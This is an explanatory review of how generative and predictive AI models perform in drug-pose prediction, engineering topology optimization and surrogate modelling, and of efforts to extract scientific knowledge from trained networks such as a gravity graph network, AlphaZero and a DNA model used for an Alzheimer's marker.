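The protein's overall fold and the location of a known type of pocket are usually safe to use if the protein is natural and has a good alignment. The pose is a good starting hypothesis when similar ligands bind similar pockets in the Protein Data Bank. It isn't a reliable way to decide whether a molecule binds at all, or to predict the effect of a drastic mutation, even when the model's confidence is high. On Mac1, when one AlphaFold 3 pose was right and another wrong, the right one had the higher confidence only about three-quarters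 of the time.

The quickest check is for overlapping atoms. The standard version rejects a pose if the distance between any ligand atom and any protein atom is less than 75% of the sum of their radii, which is about 2.6 Å for two carbon atoms. Škrinjar and colleagues found that 23.4% of predictions failed this check. Another 16% failed a check on chirality, meaning that the model had predicted the mirror image of part of the ligand, which can be a different drug.

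These checks catch many of the failures in pockets packed with phenylalanine. They don't catch ATP with a positive tail in a positive pocket, because those predictions had no obvious overlaps. Catching that error requires checking the electric charges. Passing the geometric checks is also weaker evidence of a correct prediction for newer models that correct geometry as they generate. Boltz-1x, which adds this correction to Boltz-1, fixed most of the impossible structures but was no better at placing unfamiliar ligands.

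A chemist can also repeat the mutation test on the protein of interest by filling the pocket with bulky amino acids and running the model again. If the ligand stays in place with the same confidence, the original pose is weak evidence that those contacts hold it there. Comparing the pose with the closest complex in the archive shows whether the model did more than copy a known ligand.

For important decisions, Masters and colleagues recommend molecular dynamics, which simulates how the atoms move, or binding energy calculations. These methods can show a ligand drifting out of a pocket where a co-folding model has put it. They are slower and can fail if they start from the wrong protein shape. If the predicted loop is in the wrong position, as in the 20 Mac1 structures, a chemist may need an experimental structure before the calculation is worth running.

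## Generating engineering designs

An engineer can usually check a generated part on a computer, whereas checking a drug's predicted pose can take a new laboratory experiment. The standard method is finite element analysis, which divides the part into small cells and calculates how far each one moves under load. Engineers can therefore compare how realistic a design looks with how well it works.

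### Two missing cells

Suppose a drawing of a bracket has 64 by 64 cells, each solid or empty, and a strut two cells wide is the only connection between the load and the wall. Emptying both cells at one point along the strut changes 2 of the 4,096 cells, or 0.05% of the drawing, and the bracket can no longer hold the load. Emptying two cells in an unloaded corner does no harm, but a score that counts differing cells is equally small for both changes.

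Engineers often measure stiffness by compliance, which is the applied force multiplied by the distance the loaded point moves. Lower compliance means a stiffer part. When a force pulls the strut lengthwise, every row stretches a little and the stretches add up. If the strut has 40 rows and an intact row contributes 1 unit, the compliance is

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{40}\frac{1}{k_i}$$

where $k_i$ is the stiffness of row $i$ relative to solid material. The intact strut has a compliance of 40. Design programs often allow partly filled cells during a calculation and commonly set their stiffness to the cube of their density. One row at half density then has a stiffness of 1/8 and raises the total to 47. An empty row has no stiffness at all, so the compliance becomes infinite.

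### Similarity scores against performance

*Beyond Statistical Similarity* (Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) shows two bicycle frames that most distance measures would rank as the most similar pair among thousands. Part of one frame is disconnected, and under the same load the frames' deflections differ by a factor of more than 100.

The paper then compares several generative models on similarity and engineering measures. Most are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair a generator with a second network trained to distinguish the generator's designs from real ones. In one small test, the valid designs formed rings with a forbidden region between them. A GAN trained only on valid points produced valid ones 83% of the time, compared with 71% for a variational autoencoder, an older type of generator. In another test, a plain GAN met 16% of its performance targets, while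 a GAN that also trained on performance met 43%. Regenwetter and colleagues note that the plain GAN would score better on almost every similarity measure. It also did better on one performance measure, the distance to the best known designs (0.215 against 0.315, where lower is better), although the paper's text reports the opposite.

The bicycle test used about 4,000 valid frames and 300 invalid ones, each described by 37 numbers. The researchers trained three GANs. The first only imitated valid frames, and the second also favored performance and variety. The third aimed at specific performance targets and used a classifier to avoid invalid frames. The first GAN had the best similarity scores and the worst performance scores. The third was much better at producing valid frames and had the best performance scores, but it ranked last on two of the three similarity scores.

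The third model leads partly because one of the performance scores was also its training objective. It met only slightly more of its targets than the second model, though its misses were smaller.

Another weakness of the Fréchet Inception Distance, the usual score for generated images, is that it relies on a classifier trained on photographs. It compares the activations that real and generated images produce in that classifier. Design researchers have used the score for load-bearing structures, even though it isn't clear that features learned from photographs of animals and food carry useful information about them.

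### From adversarial networks to diffusion models

Topology optimization decides where to put a limited amount of material so that a part is as stiff as possible. If $\rho$ is the density of each cell, $f$ the loads, $u$ the displacements and $K(\rho)$ the matrix of stiffnesses, the problem is

$$\min_{\rho}\; f^{\mathsf T}u \quad\text{subject to}\quad K(\rho)\,u=f \quad\text{and}\quad \text{volume}(\rho)\le V_{\max}$$

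The most common topology optimization method, SIMP, runs a finite element analysis, moves material to where it helps most, and repeats this a hundred times or more. Autodesk's "generative design" tools also use conventional optimization of this kind. A trained generator is meant to skip the repetition by producing a finished structure directly from the loads and supports.

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization* (Mazé and Ahmed, 2022) introduces a diffusion model, TopoDiff, and compares it with an earlier GAN, TopologyGAN. Mazé and Ahmed trained TopoDiff on 30,000 SIMP structures of 64 by 64 cells, covering 42 arrangements of supports, and held back five other arrangements for a harder test. Both models receive a map of the stresses in a solid block under the same load, so both start with some information about the physics. Compliance error is the percentage by which a design's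 compliance exceeds that of the SIMP design, and floating material is material not connected to the rest of the structure.

| Supports | Model | Average compliance error | Median compliance error | Designs with error above 30% | Designs with floating material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | TopologyGAN | 48.5% | 2.1% | 10.1% | 46.8% |
| Familiar | TopoDiff without guidance | 4.1% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
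| Familiar | TopoDiff with guidance | 4.4% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| New | TopologyGAN | 143.1% | 6.8% | 24.1% | 67.9% |
| New | TopoDiff without guidance | 22.1% | 1.9% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| New | TopoDiff with guidance | 18.4% | 1.8% | 8.1% | 6.2% |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few designs fail badly. No model ever left a loaded point without material.

Mazé and Ahmed attribute the GAN's failures to training that rewards a cell-by-cell match with SIMP's structures. That can't be the whole explanation, because TopoDiff without guidance also learns only by imitating those structures, yet it achieves nearly all of the improvement over the GAN.

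When Regenwetter and colleagues retested a version of TopoDiff, 6.6% of its designs had floating material. The disconnected cells made up only 0.022% of the pictures on average, so they would hardly affect a similarity score.

### Random loads and supports

Later models did better on this benchmark but often failed on more varied problems. *Optimize Any Topology* (Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues, 2025) describes OAT, a diffusion model trained on 2.2 million structures. On the benchmark, which has 42 arrangements and a single load, OAT's average compliance error was 1.74%. On random problems, where loads and supports can be anywhere, 39% of its designs failed, with compliance more than double that of the conventional design. The reported average error on these problems, 8.17%, excludes the failures.

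One of OAT's failed designs nearly matches the conventional one, but some material is slightly out of place at a support. *Diffusing the Optimal Topology* (2023) concluded from a narrower test that generative models easily learn to put material under a load. OAT's failures suggest that this was easy mainly because the test problems were so similar. The way a model receives the loads may also matter. TopoDiff receives them as an image on the same grid as the design, while OAT receives a compressed summary, which could make exact placement harder.

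OAT's failures are concentrated in particular problems, so generating more candidates helps less than its 39% failure rate suggests. The best of eight candidates still failed in 21.5% of problems, and the best of 64 in 11.5%. If each attempt failed independently 39% of the time, all eight would fail in fewer than one problem in 1,000.

Floating material also persists in other recent models. *Latent Space Diffusion for Topology Optimization* (2025) reports it in 7.4% of designs, and *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization* (2026) in 6.6% before correction, close to TopoDiff's rate in 2022. Models have improved in other respects. In *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* (2026), most designs were slightly less stiff than SIMP's, but several were stiffer and used less material. SIMP can settle on a solution that is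 better only than similar ones, so a generator trained on its output can occasionally beat it.

*OAT3D* (Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to three dimensions with 501,865 optimized structures. The model produces a candidate 44.9 times as fast as conventional optimization. Bringing the candidate's compliance within 5% of the conventional result takes ten more steps of conventional optimization, which reduces the speedup to 3.65 times.

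Generating the training data took about 51,800 hours of GPU time. One conventional optimization took 86 seconds on average on the same chips. If the 3.65-fold speed-up held there too, each new design would save about 63 seconds, and the model would have to produce roughly 3 million designs to recover the GPU time spent on the data alone. This could make sense for a widely shared model but not for one company designing a few brackets. Woldseth, Aage and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of Artificial Neural Networks in Topology Optimisation*, had already criticized the field for its strong faith in the "magic" of AI.

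### Training on designs that fail

Generative models lack a standard of performance, and engineers have tried to add one at several stages, starting with the training data. Generators are usually trained only on valid designs, although an invalid design can differ very little from a valid one. In *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on 30,000 valid ship hulls, and only 6% of the hulls it produced were valid.

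Their remedy is to train on invalid designs too. The second network in their GAN sorts designs into three classes: valid, invalid and generated. If $p_c(x)$ is how common design $x$ is in class $c$, the ideal output for that class is

$$f_c(x)=\frac{p_c(x)}{p_{\text{valid}}(x)+p_{\text{invalid}}(x)+p_{\text{generated}}(x)}$$

Dividing the output for "valid" by the output for "invalid" shows how much more common a design is among valid examples than among invalid ones. An earlier method put invalid and generated designs in one class, so it never learned this ratio.

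On some problems, the new method used an eighth as much data as an ordinary generator and produced a sixth as many invalid designs. Collecting invalid examples may take no extra work, since researchers often discard them while building a dataset. The main drawback is that a generator can avoid invalid designs by producing only a narrow range of valid ones. Regenwetter and colleagues counter this with a second penalty, for designs that are too similar to each other.

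This remedy changes the generator's own weights, so information about the constraint enters the model. But the generator learns a boundary between two sets of examples, and may not learn why a hull fails. The boundary is also unreliable where there were few examples of either kind.

### Physics inside the network

Jia, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think in Physics*, put physics into a generator more directly, with a procedure that resembles a probe:

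1. Attach a small readout to a hidden layer and have it convert the activations into physical quantities, such as density and displacement.
2. Calculate how far these quantities are from satisfying the governing equation. For a structure at rest, the error is $K(\rho)u-f$.
3. Train the generator and the readout together to reduce this error along with the usual loss.
4. Remove the readout after training, so the finished generator is no slower.

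The comparison model applied the same kind of physics penalty only to its output. On topology optimization, its compliance error was 9.24% for familiar supports and 7.93% for new ones. The paper's main results list 4.17% and 5.05% for the new method, but these come from different networks. The network with the readout on its early layers had errors of 4.17% and 9.07%, so it did worse than the comparison model on new supports. The network with the readout in the middle had errors of 7.21% and 5.05%. It did better than the comparison model on both tests, but its improvement on familiar supports was smaller than the 4.17% in the main results would imply.

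Training makes the layers encode quantities that come closer to obeying the equation. The better designs suggest that the generator also uses these quantities, but a stronger test would be to change the encoded displacement and check whether the structure responds. A design can satisfy the equation and still be bad, because a flimsy structure obeys the laws of mechanics as exactly as a stiff one. The method also requires an equation that engineers can write down.

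### Guidance and repair

Guidance leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts the design while it takes shape. TopoDiff uses two additional networks, one that estimates compliance and one that estimates the probability that the structure has no floating material. At each guided step, the program shifts the generator's proposal $\mu$ to

$$\mu' = \mu-\lambda_c\,\Sigma\,\nabla c(x)+\lambda_m\,\Sigma\,\nabla\log p_{\text{connected}}(x)$$

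Here $c$ is the estimated compliance, $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step, and the two $\lambda$ values set the strength of each push.

The two networks have to work from noisy, unfinished images. The network that detects floating material was 98.8% accurate at low noise but only 54.6% accurate when the image was mostly noise. Mazé and Ahmed therefore turn on each kind of guidance only after the noise falls below a chosen level. The rough layout may already be settled by then, which could explain why guidance had no significant effect on compliance for familiar supports. TopoDiff took 21.6 seconds per design and TopologyGAN took 0.06, although most of that difference comes from diffusion itself rather than guidance. Guidance also requires extra training data, including tens of thousands of structures that aren't optimal.

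Repairing a design after generation also leaves the model unchanged. The 2026 physics-informed transformer adjusts the densities in a finished design to remove floating material, which cut the rate of floating material from 6.6% to 0.8%. But the median compliance error and the share of designs with errors above 30% stayed the same. Removing floating material doesn't correct global design decisions, such as where the main members go, which the paper concludes cause most of the error.

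A few steps of ordinary optimization do more, because each step includes a new analysis of the loads. Ten steps cut OAT's failure rate on random problems from 39.2% to 15.9%. They also cut the failure rate of NITO, an older model that produces blurry, gray structures, from 60.0% to 16.4%. Among the designs that didn't fail, NITO's average compliance error after ten steps was 3.56%, lower than OAT's 4.31%. OAT's initial advantage therefore hardly mattered after refinement. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells, the extra steps increased OAT's time from 0.5 to 3.3 seconds, still far less than the 69 seconds for a full optimization.

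Another option is a representation that can't express certain mistakes. *TreeTOp* (2024) describes an optimizer that builds structures by combining whole solids, and related optimizers use movable bars and plates. A bar defined by its two ends and its width can't have a two-cell hole in the middle. But it can still stop short of the next bar, and the choice of solids limits the available shapes. These methods aren't trained generators, but a generator that used such a representation would avoid some errors because the format rules them out, even if it had learned nothing about loads.

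### Surrogate models

The compliance estimator in TopoDiff is a surrogate model, a fast model that stands in for a simulation. Engineers also use surrogates to search thousands of possible dimensions for a part. Tabular foundation models, which are trained on huge numbers of tables, are recent candidates for surrogates. An engineer can give one a table of simulated designs and get predictions for new designs without training it further.

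*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested four tabular foundation models on data generated from 316 physics equations and compared them with six methods fitted separately to each table, using 50 to 2,000 rows. The foundation models were the most accurate overall, and TabPFN-3 kept its lead in nearly every comparison after the researchers tuned the competing methods. Two of the four had trained on real tables, but the researchers found no physical laws among those tables' targets and no sign that the models had seen the test data.

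Predictions outside the range of the data were much less reliable. The researchers gave the models 200 exact measurements of an oscillation that gradually dies away and asked them to continue it. All four models' predictions flattened out within about half a cycle instead of continuing to oscillate. Two settled near the correct resting position, so their predictions reflected something about where the motion was heading.

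There was also no evidence that the models exploit physical units. For example, the end of a beam fixed to a wall moves by

$$\delta=\frac{4FL^3}{E\,b\,h^3}$$

where $F$ is the force at the free end, $L$, $b$ and $h$ are the beam's length, width and height, and $E$ is the stiffness of the material. This looks like a problem with five inputs. But the result can't depend on whether the engineer measures in meters or inches, so it reduces to three ratios that have no units:

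$$\frac{\delta}{h}=4\cdot\frac{F}{Eh^2}\cdot\left(\frac{L}{h}\right)^3\cdot\frac{h}{b}$$

For a model that exploited this, the problem would be about as hard as a problem with three inputs. In the tests, the models' errors varied with the number of columns in the table, and the number of ratios had little additional effect. The models receive numbers without units, so a person given the same table couldn't apply this reasoning directly either.

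When the data followed an equation exactly, the models' predictions were accurate but their uncertainty ranges were too wide. Three of the four models give such a range with each prediction. When the data contained 10% noise, the 80% ranges included the true value about 80% of the time, as they should. With exact data, this rose towards 100% as the tables got longer. The models behaved as if some noise always remained, perhaps because their training tables contained noise throughout.

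A model can also have a small average error but give many wrong answers. *TabularMath* (2026) tested an earlier version, TabPFN v2.5, on tables calculated from math problems. The model gave the exact rounded answer on 39.5% of ordinary test rows and 7.8% of rows outside the training range. In 33 groups of problems, the model's $R^2$ was above 0.8 but fewer than a fifth of its answers were exactly right.

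These models therefore look useful for predicting how designs will behave when they fall between ones that an engineer has already simulated. But a search for the best design tends to move towards extremes, where the surrogate is weakest. A beam twice as long as the longest in the table bends eight times as far, all else being equal. A surrogate whose predictions levelled off at the edge of its data would miss most of that increase, and the search might choose the long beam because it appears stiff.

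The engineer should simulate the winning designs, add the results to the table and search again. Converting the columns to ratios without units beforehand would supply the knowledge that the models don't use, though Tenachi and colleagues didn't test this. The wide ranges are a smaller problem, but they could lead an engineer to add too much safety margin or to simulate designs that the surrogate already predicts well. The researchers checked the ranges only inside the sampled region, so the ranges may be too narrow outside it.

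### Interpretability for design engineers

Interpretability seems to have been of little direct use to design engineers so far. The reported improvements come mostly from better data, simulation and optimization. Jia and colleagues' method comes closest to a practical success. It uses a readout to shape the activations during training, but it doesn't explain why a finished generator made a particular mistake.

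Some researchers have tried to link a generator's inputs to physical properties, so that a designer could change one aspect of a part by adjusting one number. In their survey of design scores, Regenwetter and colleagues call this approach promising in several fields, including the design of materials whose composition varies from place to place. Such control is a modest kind of interpretability, because a designer could use it without knowing how the network computes the result.

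Engineers also have less need to look inside a model when they can easily test its output. A finite element analysis will find a broken strut whether or not the network encoded the break. Interpretability could be more useful for OAT's repeated failures, where generating more candidates often doesn't help. When a support is misplaced, researchers could check whether its position is already wrong in the compressed summary of the problem or becomes wrong while the model generates the structure. If the summary is wrong, they would need to change how the model receives the loads and supports. Otherwise, they would need to change how it generates the structure.

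## Getting new knowledge out of a trained network

An engineer who can test a bracket has little need to know how a network designed it, but scientists often want to know what a network has learned. A network that predicts well may have found a regularity that nobody has described, and that regularity may matter more to them than the predictions. Researchers have tried to extract such knowledge from networks trained on the solar system, chess and human DNA.

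### Newton's law from a graph network

The solar system is a good test of the idea because the right answer is already known. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the movements of the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in total. NASA's Horizons system supplied their positions and velocities every 30 minutes from 1980 to 2013. The researchers trained the network on the first 30 years of data and kept the last three for checking.

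The orbit transformer had no particular place where a force ought to be. This network does, because it is a graph network, which treats each body as a point and each of the 465 pairs of bodies as a link. It calculates accelerations like this:

1. Give each body $i$ one adjustable number, $v_i$.
2. For each pair, feed the two bodies' numbers and the displacement between them, $\mathbf{r}_{ij}$, into a small neural network $f$. It returns an arrow with a size and a direction. Use the same arrow, reversed, for the other body.
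3. Add up the arrows for each body and divide by its number:

$$\mathbf{a}_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j\neq i} f(v_i, v_j, \mathbf{r}_{ij})$$

Training adjusts $f$ and all the $v_i$ until the accelerations match the data. The equation has the form of force divided by mass, so $f$ must correspond to a force and $v_i$ to a mass. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had pointed out this correspondence earlier.

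The trained network's squared error was about 0.2% of the squared acceleration, so a typical acceleration was off by 4% or 5%. Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on $f$ alone, using 500 examples of its inputs and outputs. The program tried more than 100 million formulas built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and scored them by how much accuracy they gained for their extra complexity. The winner was

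$$\mathbf{F} = -\,G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf{r}$$

This is Newton's law, since the arrow $\mathbf{r}$ has length $r$ and cancels one power of the distance.

Orbits simulated with the network drifted away from the true ones after several months, while those simulated with the formula derived from it stayed closer for longer. The researchers then replaced $f$ with the formula and fitted the masses again, which cut the average error in the masses from 9.1% to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies.

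### How much of Newton the researchers supplied

Dividing by $v_i$ applies Newton's second law. Reversing the arrow for the other body applies his third law, and adding up the arrows applies the rule for combining forces. The network receives only displacements, so it can't treat one region of space differently from another. The researchers also randomly rotated the whole solar system during training, to teach the network that direction doesn't matter.

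They made the law itself easier to learn, too. The network handles the masses, the distance and the size of the force as logarithms, and in logarithms Newton's law is just a weighted sum:

$$\log F = \log G + \log m_1 + \log m_2 - 2\log r$$

The data also helped. Horizons calculates positions from equations of motion that include gravity and that astronomers have fitted to observations, though Lemos and colleagues call the positions themselves observations. The network was therefore trained on smooth data that already obeyed the law it was supposed to find.

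It still had to find how the force depends on distance and on the two masses, along with the values of the masses and the constant. This is the content of the law of gravitation, so the result isn't trivial. But Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that it was possible only because of what they had built in.

The studies of orbit transformers leave it unclear whether the network uses force to predict positions. In the graph network, the accelerations can come only from $f$, so whatever $f$ has learned is what the network uses. But someone has to know in advance that forces between pairs are the right thing to look for. The method therefore suits a field that has an established framework but is missing a formula. It would help much less where nobody knows which quantities matter.

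### Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, plays better than any human. It isn't a generative model. It learned to win by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. It is still relevant here because nobody chose or labeled its internal features either, and chess experts can say whether an idea is new to them. It is an easier case in one respect, because winning provides a standard of what matters and a generative model's loss doesn't. A feature that AlphaZero relies on is therefore more likely to be worth learning.

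AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for directions in the network's activations that would explain why the search prefers one plan to another. They call these directions concepts, and their method has five steps:

1. Collect positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagree about the best move. Ideas learned late in training are more likely to be unfamiliar to people.
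2. Run the search on each position, and record the line of play it prefers and several that it rates as worse.
3. Find a direction $v$, involving as few activations as possible, along which the preferred line scores higher at every step. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and of a worse one, the condition is $v\cdot z_t^+ > v\cdot z_t^-$.
4. Discard concepts that can't be taught to another network.
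5. Discard concepts that human games already contain.

For step 4, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions showing the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Training another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

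For step 5, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if the main directions of the network's activity on AlphaZero's positions reconstructed it better than those on the human positions. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both steps.

The novelty test is weaker than its name suggests, because it compares games rather than what players know. Grandmasters might understand an idea well but seldom get the chance to use it. The difference between the two sets of games was also small. At the layer used for most of the analysis, the human positions spanned 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's spanned 8,269, about 5% more.

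The search for directions seems sound. When the researchers applied it to strategic themes that chess players already have names for, the directions ranked unseen examples correctly 92% of the time. Pushing the activations along the direction for a theme also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that it uses those concepts. The researchers did not test this intervention on the new concepts.

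### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. For each concept, a player tried four puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried four new ones. Nobody explained the concept in words. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
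|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. That is probably more than luck, but the human study had no control like the one the researchers used for the student network.

No group of players studied random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with AlphaZero's style or from easier puzzles in the last round. A "correct" answer means only that the player chose AlphaZero's move.

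In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further along the diagonal, which provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the opposing king's shelter, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster improved from none out of four to two out of four. Teaching didn't always work. On a concept about preferring space to material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one.

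Schut and colleagues could describe the new concepts only loosely, by relating them to familiar ones such as gaining space. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, notes that it is hard to tell how fully the players understood the concepts. Science also has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists can't rely on intuition alone, as a grandmaster can, because they have to give colleagues reasons.

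### A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

Human blood contains short fragments of DNA from dead cells. The company Prima Mente trained a generative model called Pleiades, with 7 billion weights, on DNA from tissue and blood. Its 1.9 trillion training tokens represented the letters of DNA and methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Pleiades learned mainly by predicting the next token, a task that did not involve disease.

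Prima Mente then trained a classifier on Pleiades's activations to recognize people with Alzheimer's disease. The blood samples came from 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis. Earlier research had linked the disease to changes in methylation, so the interpretability company Goodfire expected the classifier to depend on methylation. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports a different result.

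Linear probes could read both methylation and fragment length from Pleiades's last layer. To see which the classifier relied on, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and estimated each feature's contribution to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

Fragment length has a plausible connection to biology. In cells, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and a common fragment is 167 letters long, enough for one spool and the stretch that links it to the next. Unusually short fragments could be a sign of faulty DNA packing. Goodfire also reports that the activations for different lengths form a curve with special points near such lengths. It describes the curvature at 167 letters as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so this evidence is hard to use.

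The next step didn't need Pleiades at all. Goodfire took seven simple measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 in total, and kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training group. A basic statistical model combined these 11 numbers into a score. Goodfire tested it on 25 people from a separate study, along with similar models built on the markers that earlier researchers had proposed:

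| What the model measures | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Which cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Fragment length did better than chance in people from a different study, which is the project's main validated result. Fragment length's lead over methylation is much less certain, because the two intervals overlap widely and 25 people are too few to show which is better.

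On a set of Parkinson's patients and controls, the combined model scored 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the marker may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a model that fails on new data would get the same result. To rule that out, researchers would need to test Alzheimer's patients in the same way as the Parkinson's group.

Nobody has shown why the lengths differ. Goodfire says the differences may reflect the disease or correlate with something else, including artifacts of data collection. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89% success, and 97% in combination with protein markers. Those figures are for the full model, so they don't validate fragment length on its own.

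Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths, so someone could have tried them for Alzheimer's without examining a network's internals. Interpretability contributed a reason to try this signal before many others. Goodfire calls this hypothesis triage, which seems a fair and modest description.

### The model and the world

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, doubt that interpreting trained networks will lead to much scientific discovery. They write that "interpretability research is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*." A network trained to predict can organize its knowledge in any way that lowers its loss, so a correct description of that organization may not be true of anything outside the network.

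A flagpole illustrates the difference between prediction and explanation. Given the angle of the sun, you can calculate the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow, but the height explains the shadow and not the reverse. A network could use either calculation, and intervening on its activations wouldn't show which quantity explains the other. If the network calculated heights from shadows, changing the encoded shadow would change the predicted height. That would be a correct finding about the network, but reading it as a fact about flagpoles would reverse cause and effect.

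Posner and colleagues' best evidence comes from models trained on gene activity in single cells, such as Geneformer and scGPT. Researchers examining these models' attention patterns found circuits that reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. The models also failed to beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene. Posner and colleagues' starkest case is the orbit transformer, but it is weaker than they suggest because fine-tuning may have damaged what that network had learned. They accept that features in protein models match known binding sites.

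They propose changing the training to produce mechanistic world models, which are built from reusable mechanisms. Each mechanism consists of some entities and a rule for how those entities change. On this view, a good explanation covers the most observations with the fewest mechanisms. The graph network for gravity already has roughly this form, since it reuses one rule for all 465 pairs of bodies, and it is the only one of the three projects that produced a law. But its designers knew what kind of rule to expect. Mechanistic world models, which so far exist only as a proposal, are supposed to find their own entities and rules.

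Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, agree that a mechanism in a model needn't exist in the world, but conclude instead that it is a source of hypotheses. They say researchers should make the mechanism precise enough to yield predictions and test those with new data or experiments, independently of the model where possible.

Most of their paper is about finding a precise mechanism in the first place. Researchers should check that their results don't depend on the measuring method, and treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a guess to be tested. They should also distinguish the features a network uses from those it only encodes. Even a successful intervention shows only that a part matters in some way, not what it does. For example, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after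 permanent damage to the same region, the bird soon recovers. The sudden silencing disrupted the song by upsetting other regions downstream. Researchers then have to work out how the parts depend on each other, and which aspects of the mechanism stay the same in other networks or conditions.

The Alzheimer's work meets only some of these standards, since Goodfire estimated which features mattered but didn't establish what each one does. That hardly matters for finding a marker, because anyone can measure fragment lengths without Pleiades and test whether they separate patients from healthy people in a large enough trial. The trial would show whether the marker works, regardless of how accurate the account of the network is.

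This makes Hu and colleagues' position more useful for now. Posner and colleagues are right that a feature isn't a fact about the world, but researchers can still start with a network's features if they then test them independently. The objection is strongest where such tests are slow or impossible, because researchers can generate hypotheses from a network far faster than laboratories can check them.

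### Solutions that no physicist can follow

Testing a hypothesis also requires someone to understand it. Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen has developed AI programs that design physics experiments, including more sensitive gravitational-wave detectors and ways to produce quantum entanglement. Krenn and Champion (2026) write that laboratories have built many of the experiments, and that no human physicist could find some of the designs. They argue that such a design must contain ideas people can learn from, but that the ideas can be extremely hard to work out.

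Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, according to Newsroom America, and calls this the "dystopia of future science". He finds it unacceptable because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand the world from first principles. But he suggests that other tools, perhaps themselves AI, could break a solution into manageable pieces. Mathematics already has a similar problem with the proofs that OpenAI released in October.

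*A conversation with Claude*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, takes a less hopeful view. It argues that nature may contain patterns that are stable and useful but too complex for a human mind, and that AI could find and apply them without ever being able to explain them to us. Its example is language, since engineers built machines that use language without anyone writing down simple laws for it. The graph network is not evidence for or against this argument, because the law of gravity fits on one line and was bound to be easy to read.

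### When prediction is enough

People may be able to use a solution even if they can't follow it. AI predictions have already helped to design drug candidates and to let paralyzed people speak, according to The Living Library, and Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution* asks whether science should still seek understanding if prediction alone can improve lives. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that taxpayers fund research for its practical benefits rather than for the beauty of understanding, since the main US agencies for health and science research spend more than $50 billion a year, about 250 times the budget of the national arts agency. On this view, most taxpayers will probably be content if new drugs arrive without an understanding of how they work.

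The same essay also argues that understanding has practical value. A theory is a compressed description, short enough for a person to hold in mind and apply in another field. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted the planets' motions well for a thousand years, but unlike Newton's law, it applied to nothing else. Work on how the brain's visual cortex responds to edges later inspired convolutional networks, which a table of accurate predictions about neurons could not have done.

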